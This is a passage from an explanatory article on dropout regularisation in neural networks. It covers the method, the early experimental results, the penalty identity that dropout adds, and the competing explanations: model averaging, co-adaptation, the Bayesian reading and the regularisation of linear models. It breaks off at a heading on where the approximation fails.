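# Why dropout improves generalisation: what theory explains and what it does not

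## What dropout does, and what has to be explained

Dropout is a method for training artificial neural networks. Each training step switches off a random selection of the network's units, often half of those in a layer, and adjusts the rest. After training, the network runs with all its units. Networks trained this way often make fewer errors on data not used in training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method. It spread quickly, and the network that won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest used it (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Some large language models still do. Researchers have proposed many explanations of why dropout works, but none has won general acceptance.

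### Networks, training and overfitting

A feedforward neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer gives the network's answer, and the layers between the input and the final layer are called hidden layers.

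Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. A loss function, such as the squared loss (y − f)² for a target y and an output f, measures the error on one example. The training loss is the average loss over the N training examples. Its gradient lists how fast it changes with each weight, so a small step against the gradient lowers it. Computing the gradient from all N examples at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch, takes a step whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate, and repeats with another batch.

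The aim is a low expected loss on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is that expected loss minus the training loss. Hinton and colleagues explain that the gap arises because, if a network has enough units and the training set is limited, many different settings of the weights fit the training set almost perfectly, and almost all of them do worse on new data. In a longer paper, *Dropout* (Srivastava et al., 2014), the same five researchers attribute this overfitting to sampling noise, meaning patterns that exist by accident in the training set and nowhere else.

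Methods that reduce overfitting are called regularisation. The best known is weight decay, or L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Like weight decay, dropout makes the training data harder to fit, so it lowers test loss only when it narrows the gap between training and test loss by more than it raises training loss.

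### One training step

A step with dropout on one layer goes as follows.

1. For each example in the batch, the algorithm draws a mask. Every unit in the layer independently gets a random number r, which is 1 with the keep probability p and 0 with the drop probability q = 1 − p.
2. It runs the example through the network and multiplies each unit's output by r/p. A dropped unit passes on zero, and a kept unit passes on 1/p times its usual output.
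3. It computes the loss and the gradient for this thinned network. All weights into and out of a dropped unit have a gradient of zero for that example.
4. It averages the gradients over the batch, updates the weights and throws the masks away.

The factor 1/p keeps each unit's average output unchanged, because the average multiplier is p × (1/p) + q × 0 = 1. Suppose four units have outputs 3, 1, 2 and 4, the next unit gives each a weight of 0.5, and p = 1/2. Without dropout, the next unit receives a total of 5. A mask that keeps only the 3 and the 4 doubles them to 6 and 8, so the total is 7. The totals range from 0 to 10 across the sixteen possible masks, and their average is 5.

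At test time there is no mask and no rescaling. The original version left kept units unscaled during training and multiplied the weights by p at test time. Srivastava and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent if one also rescales the learning rate and the initial weights.

A layer of m units has 2ᵐ possible masks, so training visits only a tiny fraction of the thinned networks, which all share one set of weights. Srivastava and colleagues mostly kept hidden units with probability 0.5 and inputs with probability 0.8. They report that a dropout network takes two to three times as long to train, and they recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times the usual one. To stop the weights from growing too large at that rate, they also recommend a max-norm constraint, which caps the length of the vector of weights entering each unit.

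### The original evidence

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The best published result for a standard feedforward network, without extra data or built-in knowledge of images, was 160 errors on the test set. Hinton and colleagues reached about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units and capping the weights, and about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. The 160 came from someone else's network, so this comparison changes several things at once. A cleaner comparison started from a publicly available network whose initial weights came from unsupervised learning. Training with dropout reduced that network's errors to 92, from 118 with ordinary training.

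The two Toronto papers then moved to speech, photographs and text:

| Data | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, speech sounds | 22.7% | 19.7% | Hinton and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 16.6% | 15.6% | Hinton and colleagues |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% | Hinton and colleagues |
| Reuters, news articles in 50 classes | 31.05% | 29.62% | Hinton and colleagues |
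| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 43.48% | 37.20% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| House numbers from street photographs | 3.95% | 2.55% | Srivastava and colleagues |

Some of these figures are biased in favour of dropout. For TIMIT, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Hinton and colleagues tried many architectures and kept the one that performed best with dropout on held-out data. The network without dropout used the same architecture, and a separate architecture search for it might have narrowed the difference.

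In the most informative test in the 2014 paper, Srivastava and colleagues trained the same MNIST network architecture with several regularisers, tuning each on held-out data. The error rate was 1.62% with L2 regularisation alone and 1.35% with a max-norm constraint alone. Adding dropout lowered these to 1.25% and 1.05%. Dropout therefore reduced error by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points with either regulariser. Replacing L2 with max-norm, which caps the size of the weights, reduced error by nearly as much without dropout.

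They also varied the keep probability p and the amount of training data. With the architecture fixed, the test error was roughly flat for p between 0.4 and 0.8. It rose as p approached 1, where there is hardly any dropout, and at small p, where the network could no longer fit even the training data. With 100 or 500 training digits, dropout gave no improvement because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. The gain grew with more data, then shrank once overfitting was no longer much of a problem.

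### The penalty that dropout adds

In one setting the average effect of the masks has an exact and simple form. Take a network with a single output and squared loss, and apply dropout to the last hidden layer only. Write cⱼ for the contribution of unit j, meaning its output times its outgoing weight. The full network's output is then

f = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ,

and under a mask the output is

f̃ = (r₁/p)c₁ + (r₂/p)c₂ + … + (rₘ/p)cₘ.

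Each factor r/p has mean 1, so the average of f̃ over masks is f. The mean of (r/p)² is p × (1/p²) = 1/p, so each factor has variance 1/p − 1 = q/p. The units drop out independently, which means that their variances add:

variance of f̃ over masks = (q/p)(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²).

Now write the error of the thinned network as y − f̃ = (y − f) − (f̃ − f), square it, and average over masks. The cross term vanishes because f̃ − f averages to zero. What remains is

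average of (y − f̃)² = (y − f)² + (q/p)(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²).

Averaging over the N training examples gives the dropout criterion, the training loss averaged over all masks, which dropout training minimises on average. It equals the ordinary training loss plus a dropout penalty. This penalty is the mask variance, which measures how much the output for one input varies over masks, averaged here over the training inputs. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) prove the same identity in *Dropout* for networks with one hidden layer and several outputs. There the penalty is q/p times a sum over hidden units, where each unit contributes the squared length of its outgoing weight vector times the average of its squared output.

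Suppose p = 1/2, so that q/p = 1, and the full output is 2. If two units contribute 1 each, the four masks give outputs of 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If 200 units contribute 0.01 each, the output is still 2, but the penalty is 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. If two units contribute 3 and −1, the output is again 2, but the penalty is 10. At equal training loss, the dropout criterion is therefore lower for networks that spread the output over many units, and higher for networks in which some units partly cancel others. The penalty depends only on the inputs and the weights, not on the targets y.

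The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the random factors, so any noise with mean 1 and variance q/p gives the same penalty. Srivastava and colleagues replaced the masks with Gaussian noise and found an error of 0.95% on MNIST, compared with 1.08% for masks, and 12.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.6%. The identity does not cover their classifiers, which used dropout in several layers, but the result suggests that switching units off completely is not essential.

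The identity fails when the masks act on an earlier layer, because the thinned signal then passes through a non-linear function. Suppose a ReLU unit receives contributions of 1 and −1, so its input sum and output are both 0. With p = 1/2, the four possible masks give sums of 0, 2, −2 and 0, and the average output after the ReLU is 0.5. The masks therefore shift the mean as well as adding variance.

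Even where the penalty is exact, it describes only the average dropout step. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, write the gradient of a dropout step as the gradient of the training loss, plus the gradient of the dropout penalty, plus noise that averages to zero over masks. Adding the penalty to the loss instead of using dropout would reproduce the first two terms but not the noise.

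### Some terms from the theory

A function is **convex** if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Convex functions are easy to minimise because every local minimum is as low as any other point on the graph. Adding a hidden layer makes a network's loss non-convex, even when the network is very small. Take an input of 1 and a single linear hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, so that the output is uv. If the target is 1, the loss (1 − uv)² is 0 at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but 1 halfway between them, at u = v = 0. The dropout penalty, (q/p)u²v², is also non-convex, since it is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) but q/p at their midpoint, (1, 1).

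A **generalisation bound** is a proved upper limit on the loss on new data, or on the generalisation gap, that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. It is vacuous if it exceeds a limit that is trivially true, as a bound of 130% on an error rate does. Papers differ in which gap they bound. *Dropout Training, Data-dependent Regularization, and Generalization Bounds* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compares the loss on new data with the dropout criterion, which already contains the penalty, rather than with the ordinary training loss.

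Many bounds rest on **Rademacher complexity**, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Each training input is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the best agreement any function in the class achieves with the signs, averaged over all draws of the signs. A class with one function scores 0. If outputs lie between −1 and +1, a class that can match every pattern of signs scores 1, and its good fit to real labels is then no evidence that it will do well on new data.

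The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** from a distribution Q to a distribution P is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero if the two are the same and grows as Q puts more probability where P puts little. If P gives eight options equal probability and Q gives one of them probability 1, the divergence is ln 8, about 2.1. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, uses it to penalise a learned distribution over networks for differing from one fixed before training.

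The word "variance" has at least four meanings in this literature:

| Name | What varies | What stays fixed | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask variance | The output for one input, from mask to mask | The weights and the input | The penalty identity; the bounds of Mou and colleagues |
| Training-set variance | The learned weights, from one training set to another | The learning algorithm | A bound by McAllester that charges for this variation |
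| Loss variance | The loss, from example to example | The network | Refinements of bounds for a single network |
| Gradient variance | The update, from step to step, as masks or batches differ | The weights before the step | The zero-mean noise that Chizat and colleagues separate out |

Dropout creates mask variance, which is zero without it. Arguments that dropout helps by reducing variance usually concern variance across training sets. Dropout can add the first kind while reducing the second, and a bound on one does not by itself imply anything about the other.

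### Two separate claims

The claim that nobody has explained dropout's success is easily confused with the claim that its effect on the training objective is highly non-convex. The second claim is mathematical, and without "highly" it has been proved. Helmbold and Long (2014) showed that the dropout penalty can be non-convex even in linear classification with a convex loss. In networks with hidden layers, the loss is already non-convex without dropout. "Highly" adds little unless the writer names a measure of degree, since a function is either convex or not.

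Convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding dropout. The penalty (q/p)u²v² is non-convex, but its form shows exactly what it penalises. Srivastava and colleagues show that dropout on the inputs of a linear regression amounts to a form of weight decay, a convex penalty, but that alone does not establish whether the error on new data will fall. Non-convexity does weaken one explanation, that dropout works by averaging the thinned networks. Mou and colleagues point out that the full network averages the thinned networks' weights, not their predictions, and that when the loss is non-convex, averaged weights can have a much larger loss than the weights that went into the average.

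Several groups studying dropout have reported that its success is not fully explained. Mou and colleagues called the theoretical understanding of dropout "very vague" in 2018. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Expansion*, wrote that insights into the mechanisms behind its success "are still lacking". Chizat and colleagues describe the original intuitions, that dropout prevents co-adaptation and approximates an average over many networks, as still hypothetical. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, write that explanations "remain sparse" and that practitioners often choose drop probabilities by rule of thumb. These remarks come from the introductions of papers that propose their own theories, so the researchers have some reason to make the gap look wide. But the four groups used different methods and wrote over seven years, and none of them treats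 an earlier account as sufficient.

A full explanation would let someone who knows the network, the data and the training procedure predict before training whether dropout will lower the error on new data, by how much, and which drop probability is best. It would have to account for some hard cases. Dropout did not help with 100 training digits but helped a good deal with 50,000. Mou and colleagues mention reports that it stops helping in networks with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, compared regularisers on ten data sets and found that the benefit depends on the data, that regularisation often hurts, and that dropout may be ineffective on smaller models and data sets.

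Mori and Mignacco make such a prediction for a simplified two-layer network, deriving a formula for the best keep probability, p, early in training. The best p falls as the labels become noisier and as the number of hidden units grows. But their network trains on a fresh example at every step, so it cannot overfit by memorising a limited training set, which is the problem Hinton and colleagues designed dropout to solve.

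## Model averaging, co-adaptation and Bayesian inference: the first explanations

When Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, they argued that it works because it trains a huge number of thinned networks and averages them with little computation, and because it stops hidden units from depending on one another. Other researchers later reinterpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference.

### Model averaging

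A network with m droppable units contains 2ᵐ thinned networks, because each unit is either on or off. Twenty such units give more than a million. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually lowers the error. For squared loss, the error of any group of networks' mean output is lower than their average error by the variance of their outputs, which follows from the same identity as the dropout penalty. Bagging trains each network on its own random resample of the training set and averages the predictions, so a hundred networks need a hundred training runs. Hinton and colleagues describe dropout as an extreme form of bagging, in which each thinned network trains on a single example and shares its weights with all the others.

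At test time dropout makes one pass through the full network. That pass gives the average of the thinned networks if the output is linear and the masks act only on the last hidden layer, as the previous section showed, but it may not if masks act elsewhere. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns a score sₖ for each class into the probability exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …). Masks on the last hidden layer change the scores linearly, so the average of each score over masks is the full network's score. The logarithm of a class's probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every class. Averaging these logarithms over masks and exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities. For each class, this mean equals the exponential of the full network's score times a factor shared by all classes. Rescaling the geometric means to add up to 1 removes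 that factor and leaves exactly the full network's probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes, p = 1/2, and two units that each add 1 to the lead of class A over class B. Dropout doubles the units it keeps, so the four masks give leads of 0, 2, 2 and 4, and probabilities for A of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. The full network has a lead of 2 and gives A a probability of 0.88, which is the normalised geometric mean of the four predictions. Their ordinary average is 0.81.

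Hinton and colleagues note that the full network's log probability for the correct answer is at least the average of the thinned networks' log probabilities. Because this guarantee does not compare the full network with one trained without dropout, it cannot by itself show that dropout lowers test error.

Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout*, extended the analysis to several layers of logistic units, which turn their input sum into a number between 0 and 1. They follow each unit's average output over masks, layer by layer. The average input sum of a unit is the weighted sum of the average outputs below it. The logistic function of that average sum is exactly the normalised geometric mean of the unit's outputs. The only approximation is to use this geometric mean in place of the ordinary mean, which the next layer needs. If E is a unit's mean output and V its variance over masks,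 the difference between the two means is roughly

V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V).

The difference is small when the output hardly depends on the mask, or when E is close to 1/2. The formula is only a rough guide. In the two-class example, E is 0.81 and V is 0.034, so the formula gives a difference of about 0.02 in size, but the true difference is 0.07.

These errors could build up in a deep network, but Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The dropout learning algorithm*, argue that they behave like small random errors centred near zero and partly cancel. As a check, they fixed the weights of an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 1,200 units and drew 10,000 masks. The gap between a unit's average output over these masks and its output in the full network grew very slowly with depth. Their argument for deep networks rests on first-order approximations, and they leave open whether the errors add up in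 very large layers. For ReLU units, they find that the approximation is good when the input sum varies little over masks compared with its distance from zero, where the function bends.

Mou and colleagues' objection that the full network averages weights, not predictions, applies to these deeper networks. It does not apply to the exact single-layer results, because there the two kinds of averaging agree. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) gives a small ReLU network with masks on the inputs and the hidden layer. The full network's squared error on one example is 64, while the average for its thinned versions is 54. The guarantee that the full network beats the average thinned network therefore no longer holds once masks act below a non-linearity. Such examples show that the averaging can go wrong, but not that it does in trained networks, where all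 the thinned networks share one set of weights that training has adjusted to work under many masks.

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, tested how well one pass through the full network approximates the average of its thinned networks. For each of seven two-class tasks, they trained 50 networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, small enough to run all 2²⁰ thinned networks on every test example. The error of the full network did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean on any task. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean changed the test error by at most 0.75 percentage points.

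Their next experiment tested whether averaging accounts for the benefit. On the full MNIST task, the best of 50 networks trained with dropout had a test error of 1.06%. They then trained 360 separate networks with the same settings, each on its own resample of the data and with one mask fixed throughout, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble had a test error of 1.66%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the settings had been tuned for dropout and 360 networks are far fewer than 2ᵐ. Still, the ensemble did worse than even the poorly tuned dropout networks, which suggests that sharing weights improves generalisation in a way that averaging alone does not. Bagging theory does little to explain this, because it assumes separately trained networks, while most thinned networks never receive a training step of their own.

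Ordinary dropout updates each thinned network to improve that network's own prediction. In a further experiment, Warde-Farley and colleagues tested "dropout boosting", which uses the same masks but updates each thinned network to improve the prediction of the whole ensemble, approximated by the full network. Across 50 matched networks, dropout boosting did no better on average than training without dropout, while ordinary dropout had a consistent advantage, so the noise from the masks was not enough to produce dropout's benefit.

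The penalty from the previous section suggests why. Take squared loss with masks on the last hidden layer, and a unit with output hⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ. Dropout changes vⱼ in proportion to (y − f̃)(rⱼ/p)hⱼ, where f̃ is the thinned output. The average of this over masks is

(y − f)hⱼ − (q/p)vⱼhⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary training step and the second comes from the dropout penalty. Boosting replaces f̃ with the full output f, so the average step becomes (y − f)hⱼ, and the penalty disappears while the noise remains. The MNIST networks had softmax outputs and masks in several layers, so the calculation covers them only by analogy, but it fits the finding that dropout's benefit disappeared under boosting.

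### Co-adaptation

Hinton and colleagues use "co-adaptation" to mean that a feature detector helps only in combination with several other specific detectors. Such combinations can fit accidents of the training set. Because dropout can remove any unit at any training step, each unit has to be useful in many contexts, not just alongside particular other units. They compare this to a theory that sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work only together. As evidence, they displayed 100 first-layer features from a network trained with dropout and 100 from one trained without it. The dropout features looked like pen strokes, and the others were hard to interpret. Simpler features are consistent with the claim, but the images do not measure how much the units depend on one another.

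Helmbold and Long challenge the claim with a simple task. It has two inputs and two equally likely examples, (0, 0) with target 0 and (1, 1) with target 1. The target rises with the inputs, and a network with no negative weights can fit it perfectly by computing (x₁ + x₂)/2. Helmbold and Long prove that if dropout acts on the inputs and the hidden units with p = 1/2, and the hidden layers are wide enough, every network that minimises the dropout criterion has at least one negative weight.

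To see why, follow the masks on the inputs. They turn (1, 1) into (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2), with probability 1/4 each, and the target stays 1. The input (0, 0) therefore arrives with target 0 half of the time and with target 1 an eighth of the time. The best output for it is 0.2, at a cost of

1/2 × 0.2² + 1/8 × 0.8² = 0.10.

No network can avoid this loss, but one that outputs 1 for each of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) has no other loss.

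A pair of ReLU units makes this possible, with one computing max(0, x₁) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs sum to 2 for each of the three inputs, so 0.2 plus 0.4 times the sum is 1. Masks on the hidden layer add noise, but averaging over many copies of the pair, each with a small outgoing weight, reduces it. With one hidden layer of m units, the criterion is 0.10 + 0.48/m, or 0.1024 for 200 units.

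Without negative weights, the hidden units can only compute increasing convex functions of the inputs. Adding the second input then raises the output at least as much when the first is present as when it is absent. Write a, b and c for the outputs when the masks keep no input, one input and both. The condition is c − b ≥ b − a, and the values 0.2, 1 and 1 violate it. The criterion is at least

[4a² + (a − 1)² + 2(b − 1)² + (c − 1)²]/8,

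and its smallest value under the condition is 0.125, at a = 0.25, b = 0.75 and c = 1.25.

| Inputs kept from (1, 1) | Probability | Best output without negative weights | Output with negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Dropout criterion, very wide network | | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The negative weights can reduce the variance over dropout masks. Among networks whose output is 0.2 when no input survives and 0.8 on average over the masks, this variance can be as low as 0.12 with negative weights but is at least 0.18 without them. The criterion falls in both cases as the number of inputs grows, but much faster with negative weights. For 64 inputs and very wide layers, Helmbold and Long's formulas give a criterion above 0.0004 without negative weights and practically zero with them.

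The network with pairs has the lower criterion here, but it does worse at test time. The input is then (1, 1), which never occurs under these masks. The unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) is 0, the pair's total is 1 instead of 2, and the output is 0.6. The best network without negative weights gives 0.75, which is closer to the target of 1. Over both examples its loss is 0.0625, against 0.10 for the network with pairs. Other weights might reach the same criterion with a better output at (1, 1), but the criterion alone does not favour them when the layer is very wide. Helmbold and Long give a similar warning based on their theorem, that dropout may use part of a wide layer's capacity to control variance that dropout itself created.

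They call this use of negative weights "arguably" a form of co-adaptation. The unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) is a backup for the unit max(0, x₁) and responds only when x₁ is missing. Its weight of −1 makes sense only because the other unit covers the remaining cases.

Arora and colleagues reply that dropout does break co-adaptation. They define the flow of a hidden unit as the size of its outgoing weight times the root mean square of its output, and say that units co-adapt when a few of them carry most of the flow. For masks on the hidden layer, the dropout penalty is q/p times the sum of the squared flows, so it favours an even spread. They measure the spread by dividing the sum of the flows by √(m × the sum of the squared flows), where m is the number of hidden units. The result is 1 if all units contribute equally and about 1/√m if one unit dominates. If two units out of 200 share all the flow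 equally, it is 0.1.

The experiments used networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart with drop probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Higher drop probabilities gave a more even spread and a smaller generalisation gap. At a fixed drop probability, wider networks had a less even spread. Training without dropout also moved towards an even spread, so dropout strengthens an existing tendency.

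Helmbold and Long do not mean the same thing by "co-adaptation" as Arora and colleagues. In the network built from pairs, half the units are inactive without masks and the other half carry equal flow, so Arora and colleagues' measure is √(1/2), or about 0.71, however wide the layer. By that standard the network has little co-adaptation, although each backup unit depends on a partner. The measure can also miss dependence entirely. If 100 units contribute +1 and 100 contribute −1, all flows are equal and the measure is 1, yet the output is 0 only because the two halves cancel. The settings also differ, since Helmbold and Long's negative weights respond to masks on the inputs, while Arora and colleagues apply masks only to the hidden layer.

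Both results can therefore be true, since dropout on a hidden layer spreads the output over more units, while dropout on the inputs can make units depend on one another in new ways. Neither result settles the original claim that units come to be useful only alongside particular other units, and that this dependence makes a network do badly on new data. Warde-Farley and colleagues also leave open how much of dropout's benefit comes from averaging and how much from units that work in many contexts.

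### Dropout as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference treats the weights of a network as uncertain. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that is fixed before training, and uses the data to update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. It then averages the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior. For neural networks the posterior is too complicated to compute, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, as measured by the KL divergence. Finding the closest distribution Q amounts to minimising the average misfit of networks drawn from Q plus the KL divergence from Q to the prior.

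Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, chose a variational family that matches dropout. A draw from Q is a fixed set of weight matrices with randomly chosen columns set to zero, which is what a dropout mask does. The average misfit is then the dropout criterion, and the KL term for a Gaussian prior is approximately weight decay. Training with dropout and weight decay therefore approximately minimises the variational objective. The underlying Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built by feeding the output of one random function into the next. The result holds for networks of any depth and with any non-linearity, as long as dropout is applied before every layer of weights.

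The practical benefit is an estimate of uncertainty that takes little computation. One leaves the masks on at test time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the mean output as the prediction. The variance across masks, plus a constant for noise in the data, measures the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani note that the averaging was already known as model averaging, and that their contribution is to interpret the spread as uncertainty. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them on inputs far outside the data. Standard dropout gave a wrong prediction with no indication of uncertainty. With the masks on, the predictions were also wrong, but they varied widely from mask to mask, which indicated that they were unreliable.

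Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the KL divergence in Gal and Ghahramani's version is undefined, and so is the quantity that training supposedly minimises. Q puts all its probability on a finite number of weight settings, because each group of weights is either zero or at its learned value. A Gaussian prior gives any finite set of points probability zero, which leaves a zero in the denominator of the divergence. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested blurring Q with a little Gaussian noise, and Gal had suggested restricting both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that, as the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, both repairs lead to the same limit once one subtracts a term that grows without bound and does not depend on the weights. Using this limit leaves the training steps unchanged. But the limit is not a true divergence,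 because its minimum is not zero, and they warn that using it to choose the settings of the prior may favour settings where Q fits well.

Their other objection concerns a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise and uses a prior proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w. This prior has infinite total probability near w = 0. If the data do not rule out w = 0, the posterior also has infinite total probability, so Q has no proper posterior to approximate. Cutting off the prior near zero and at large values does not help, because the posterior mean can then be zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how one moves the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues suggest that the variant works as training with an added penalty, not for Bayesian reasons.

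In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani write that the Bayesian reading explains dropout's "ability to avoid over-fitting". A match between the two objectives is not enough to show this. Averaging over a posterior predicts well if the prior suits the problem and Q is close to the posterior, but the derivation establishes neither. It uses a Gaussian prior for convenience and finds the best Q in a family that dropout defines, which may still be far from the posterior.

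A model with a single weight shows how far the variance under dropout masks can be from the variance of a Bayesian posterior. Let the output be w for every example, let the targets average 2, and drop the weight with probability 1/2, doubling it when it is kept. Leaving weight decay aside, dropout training minimises (2 − w)² + w² plus a constant, which gives w = 1. The output under the masks is then 0 or 2, with a variance of 1, whether there are ten examples or ten million. A Bayesian posterior for the same model, with a Gaussian prior and noise of known size, would narrow around 2 as the number of examples grew. The mask variance here depends on the drop probability and the size of the weight, not on how precisely the data determine the weight. In a large network the learned weights can make the mask variance depend on the data, as in the carbon dioxide example, but the derivation does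 not ensure that it matches the posterior variance.

Even a good estimate of uncertainty would only show a user which predictions to distrust, not explain why training with masks makes predictions better on average. The variational objective contains a KL term like the one in PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the loss on new data. But when Q is the distribution over weights produced by the masks and the prior is Gaussian, the KL divergence is infinite, so the bound is vacuous.

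## Single-layer models, where the penalty can be written down

In a model without hidden layers, dropout masks the input features directly, and the dropout penalty has an explicit formula. Linear and logistic regression are the standard cases. Their ordinary training loss is convex, so any non-convexity comes from the dropout penalty.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one weight for each feature. Feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ. With squared loss, the calculation that gave the penalty for a network's last hidden layer carries over, and the penalty on one example is (q/p)(w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …). Write sⱼ² for the average of xⱼ² over the training examples. Then

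dropout penalty = (q/p)(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + …).

Dividing each feature by its typical size sⱼ and multiplying its weight by sⱼ gives zⱼ = xⱼ/sⱼ and vⱼ = sⱼwⱼ. The predictions do not change, because vⱼzⱼ = wⱼxⱼ, and the penalty becomes (q/p)(v₁² + v₂² + …). This is weight decay (called ridge regression in statistics) of strength q/p on features rescaled to a mean square of 1.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have typical sizes 1 and 10, and the target is y = x₁ + 0.1x₂, so that both matter equally. For a feature with typical size s and true weight w*, the dropout criterion is s²(w* − w)² + (q/p)s²w², which is lowest at w = pw*. With p = 1/2, dropout halves both weights, to 0.5 and 0.05. Weight decay of strength 1 gives 0.5 and 0.099, so it halves the first weight but barely changes the second. Measuring the second feature in units ten times larger would change the predictions under weight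 decay but not under dropout. Duvenaud (2013), in *ICML Highlight*, suggests that this insensitivity to scale may be useful in deep networks, where the size of hidden units' outputs can change during training.

Dropout shrinks a signal that one feature carries much more than a signal that many correlated features share. If k features are identical copies, the penalty is lowest when they share the weight equally, and dropout then multiplies their joint contribution by 1/(1 + q/(pk)). With p = 1/2 the factor is 0.5 for a single feature, 0.67 for two copies and 0.99 for a hundred. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, derive the general version of this formula for features of equal size. They also show that the minimiser of the dropout criterion always shrinks the training targets towards zero, so it does not fit them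 exactly even when there are more features than examples.

Shrinking the weights can lower the error on new data because it reduces training-set variance. Take uncorrelated features again, and let V be the variance of the ordinary least-squares estimate of a weight over fresh draws of the noise in the targets. Dropout multiplies the estimate by p, which changes its expected squared error from V to q²w*² + p²V. With p = 1/2, the error falls if w*² < 3V, which means the true weight is smaller in magnitude than about 1.7 times the standard error of its least-squares estimate. V falls as the training set grows while p stays the same, so a fixed drop probability that helps with little data eventually does harm.

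### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and predicts that the label y is 1, rather than 0, with probability π = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its loss on one example is ln(1 + eˢ) − ys. Masks leave the average score unchanged, so the term with the label averages to what it was before, and the penalty on the example is

average over masks of ln(1 + e^s̃), minus ln(1 + eˢ),

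where s̃ is the score under a mask. The label has dropped out. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that the same happens in every generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression.

To make the formula readable, they approximate ln(1 + eˢ) by a parabola around the unmasked score. The linear term averages to zero. The second derivative is π(1 − π), which leaves

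penalty on one example ≈ ½ π(1 − π) × (q/p)(w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …).

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.09 for 0.9 and about 0.01 for 0.99, so confident predictions add little to the penalty. This is because ln(1 + eˢ) is almost a straight line when s is far from zero, and symmetric noise in s averages out on a straight line.

Under this approximation, a weight adds to the penalty only on examples where its feature is present and the prediction is uncertain. A rare word that determines a document's label whenever it appears can therefore have a large weight with little penalty, while weight decay penalises the weight regardless of how often the word appears. Wager and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data designed to suit dropout, with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. All features had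 the same mean square, so rescaling alone could not help. With 75 training examples and tuned settings, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that had an active informative feature, against 66% for weight decay. Over all test examples, most of which contained no signal, accuracy was 55% for dropout and 53% for weight decay.

On six text-classification data sets, minimising dropout's approximate penalty directly gave accuracy 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points higher than weight decay did. These runs drew no dropout masks, so the gain came from the penalty and not from noise in the updates. Because the penalty does not involve labels, Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled documents. This raised accuracy by a further 0.5 to 1.4 points on five data sets and lowered it by 0.9 points on the sixth.

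### Where the approximation fails

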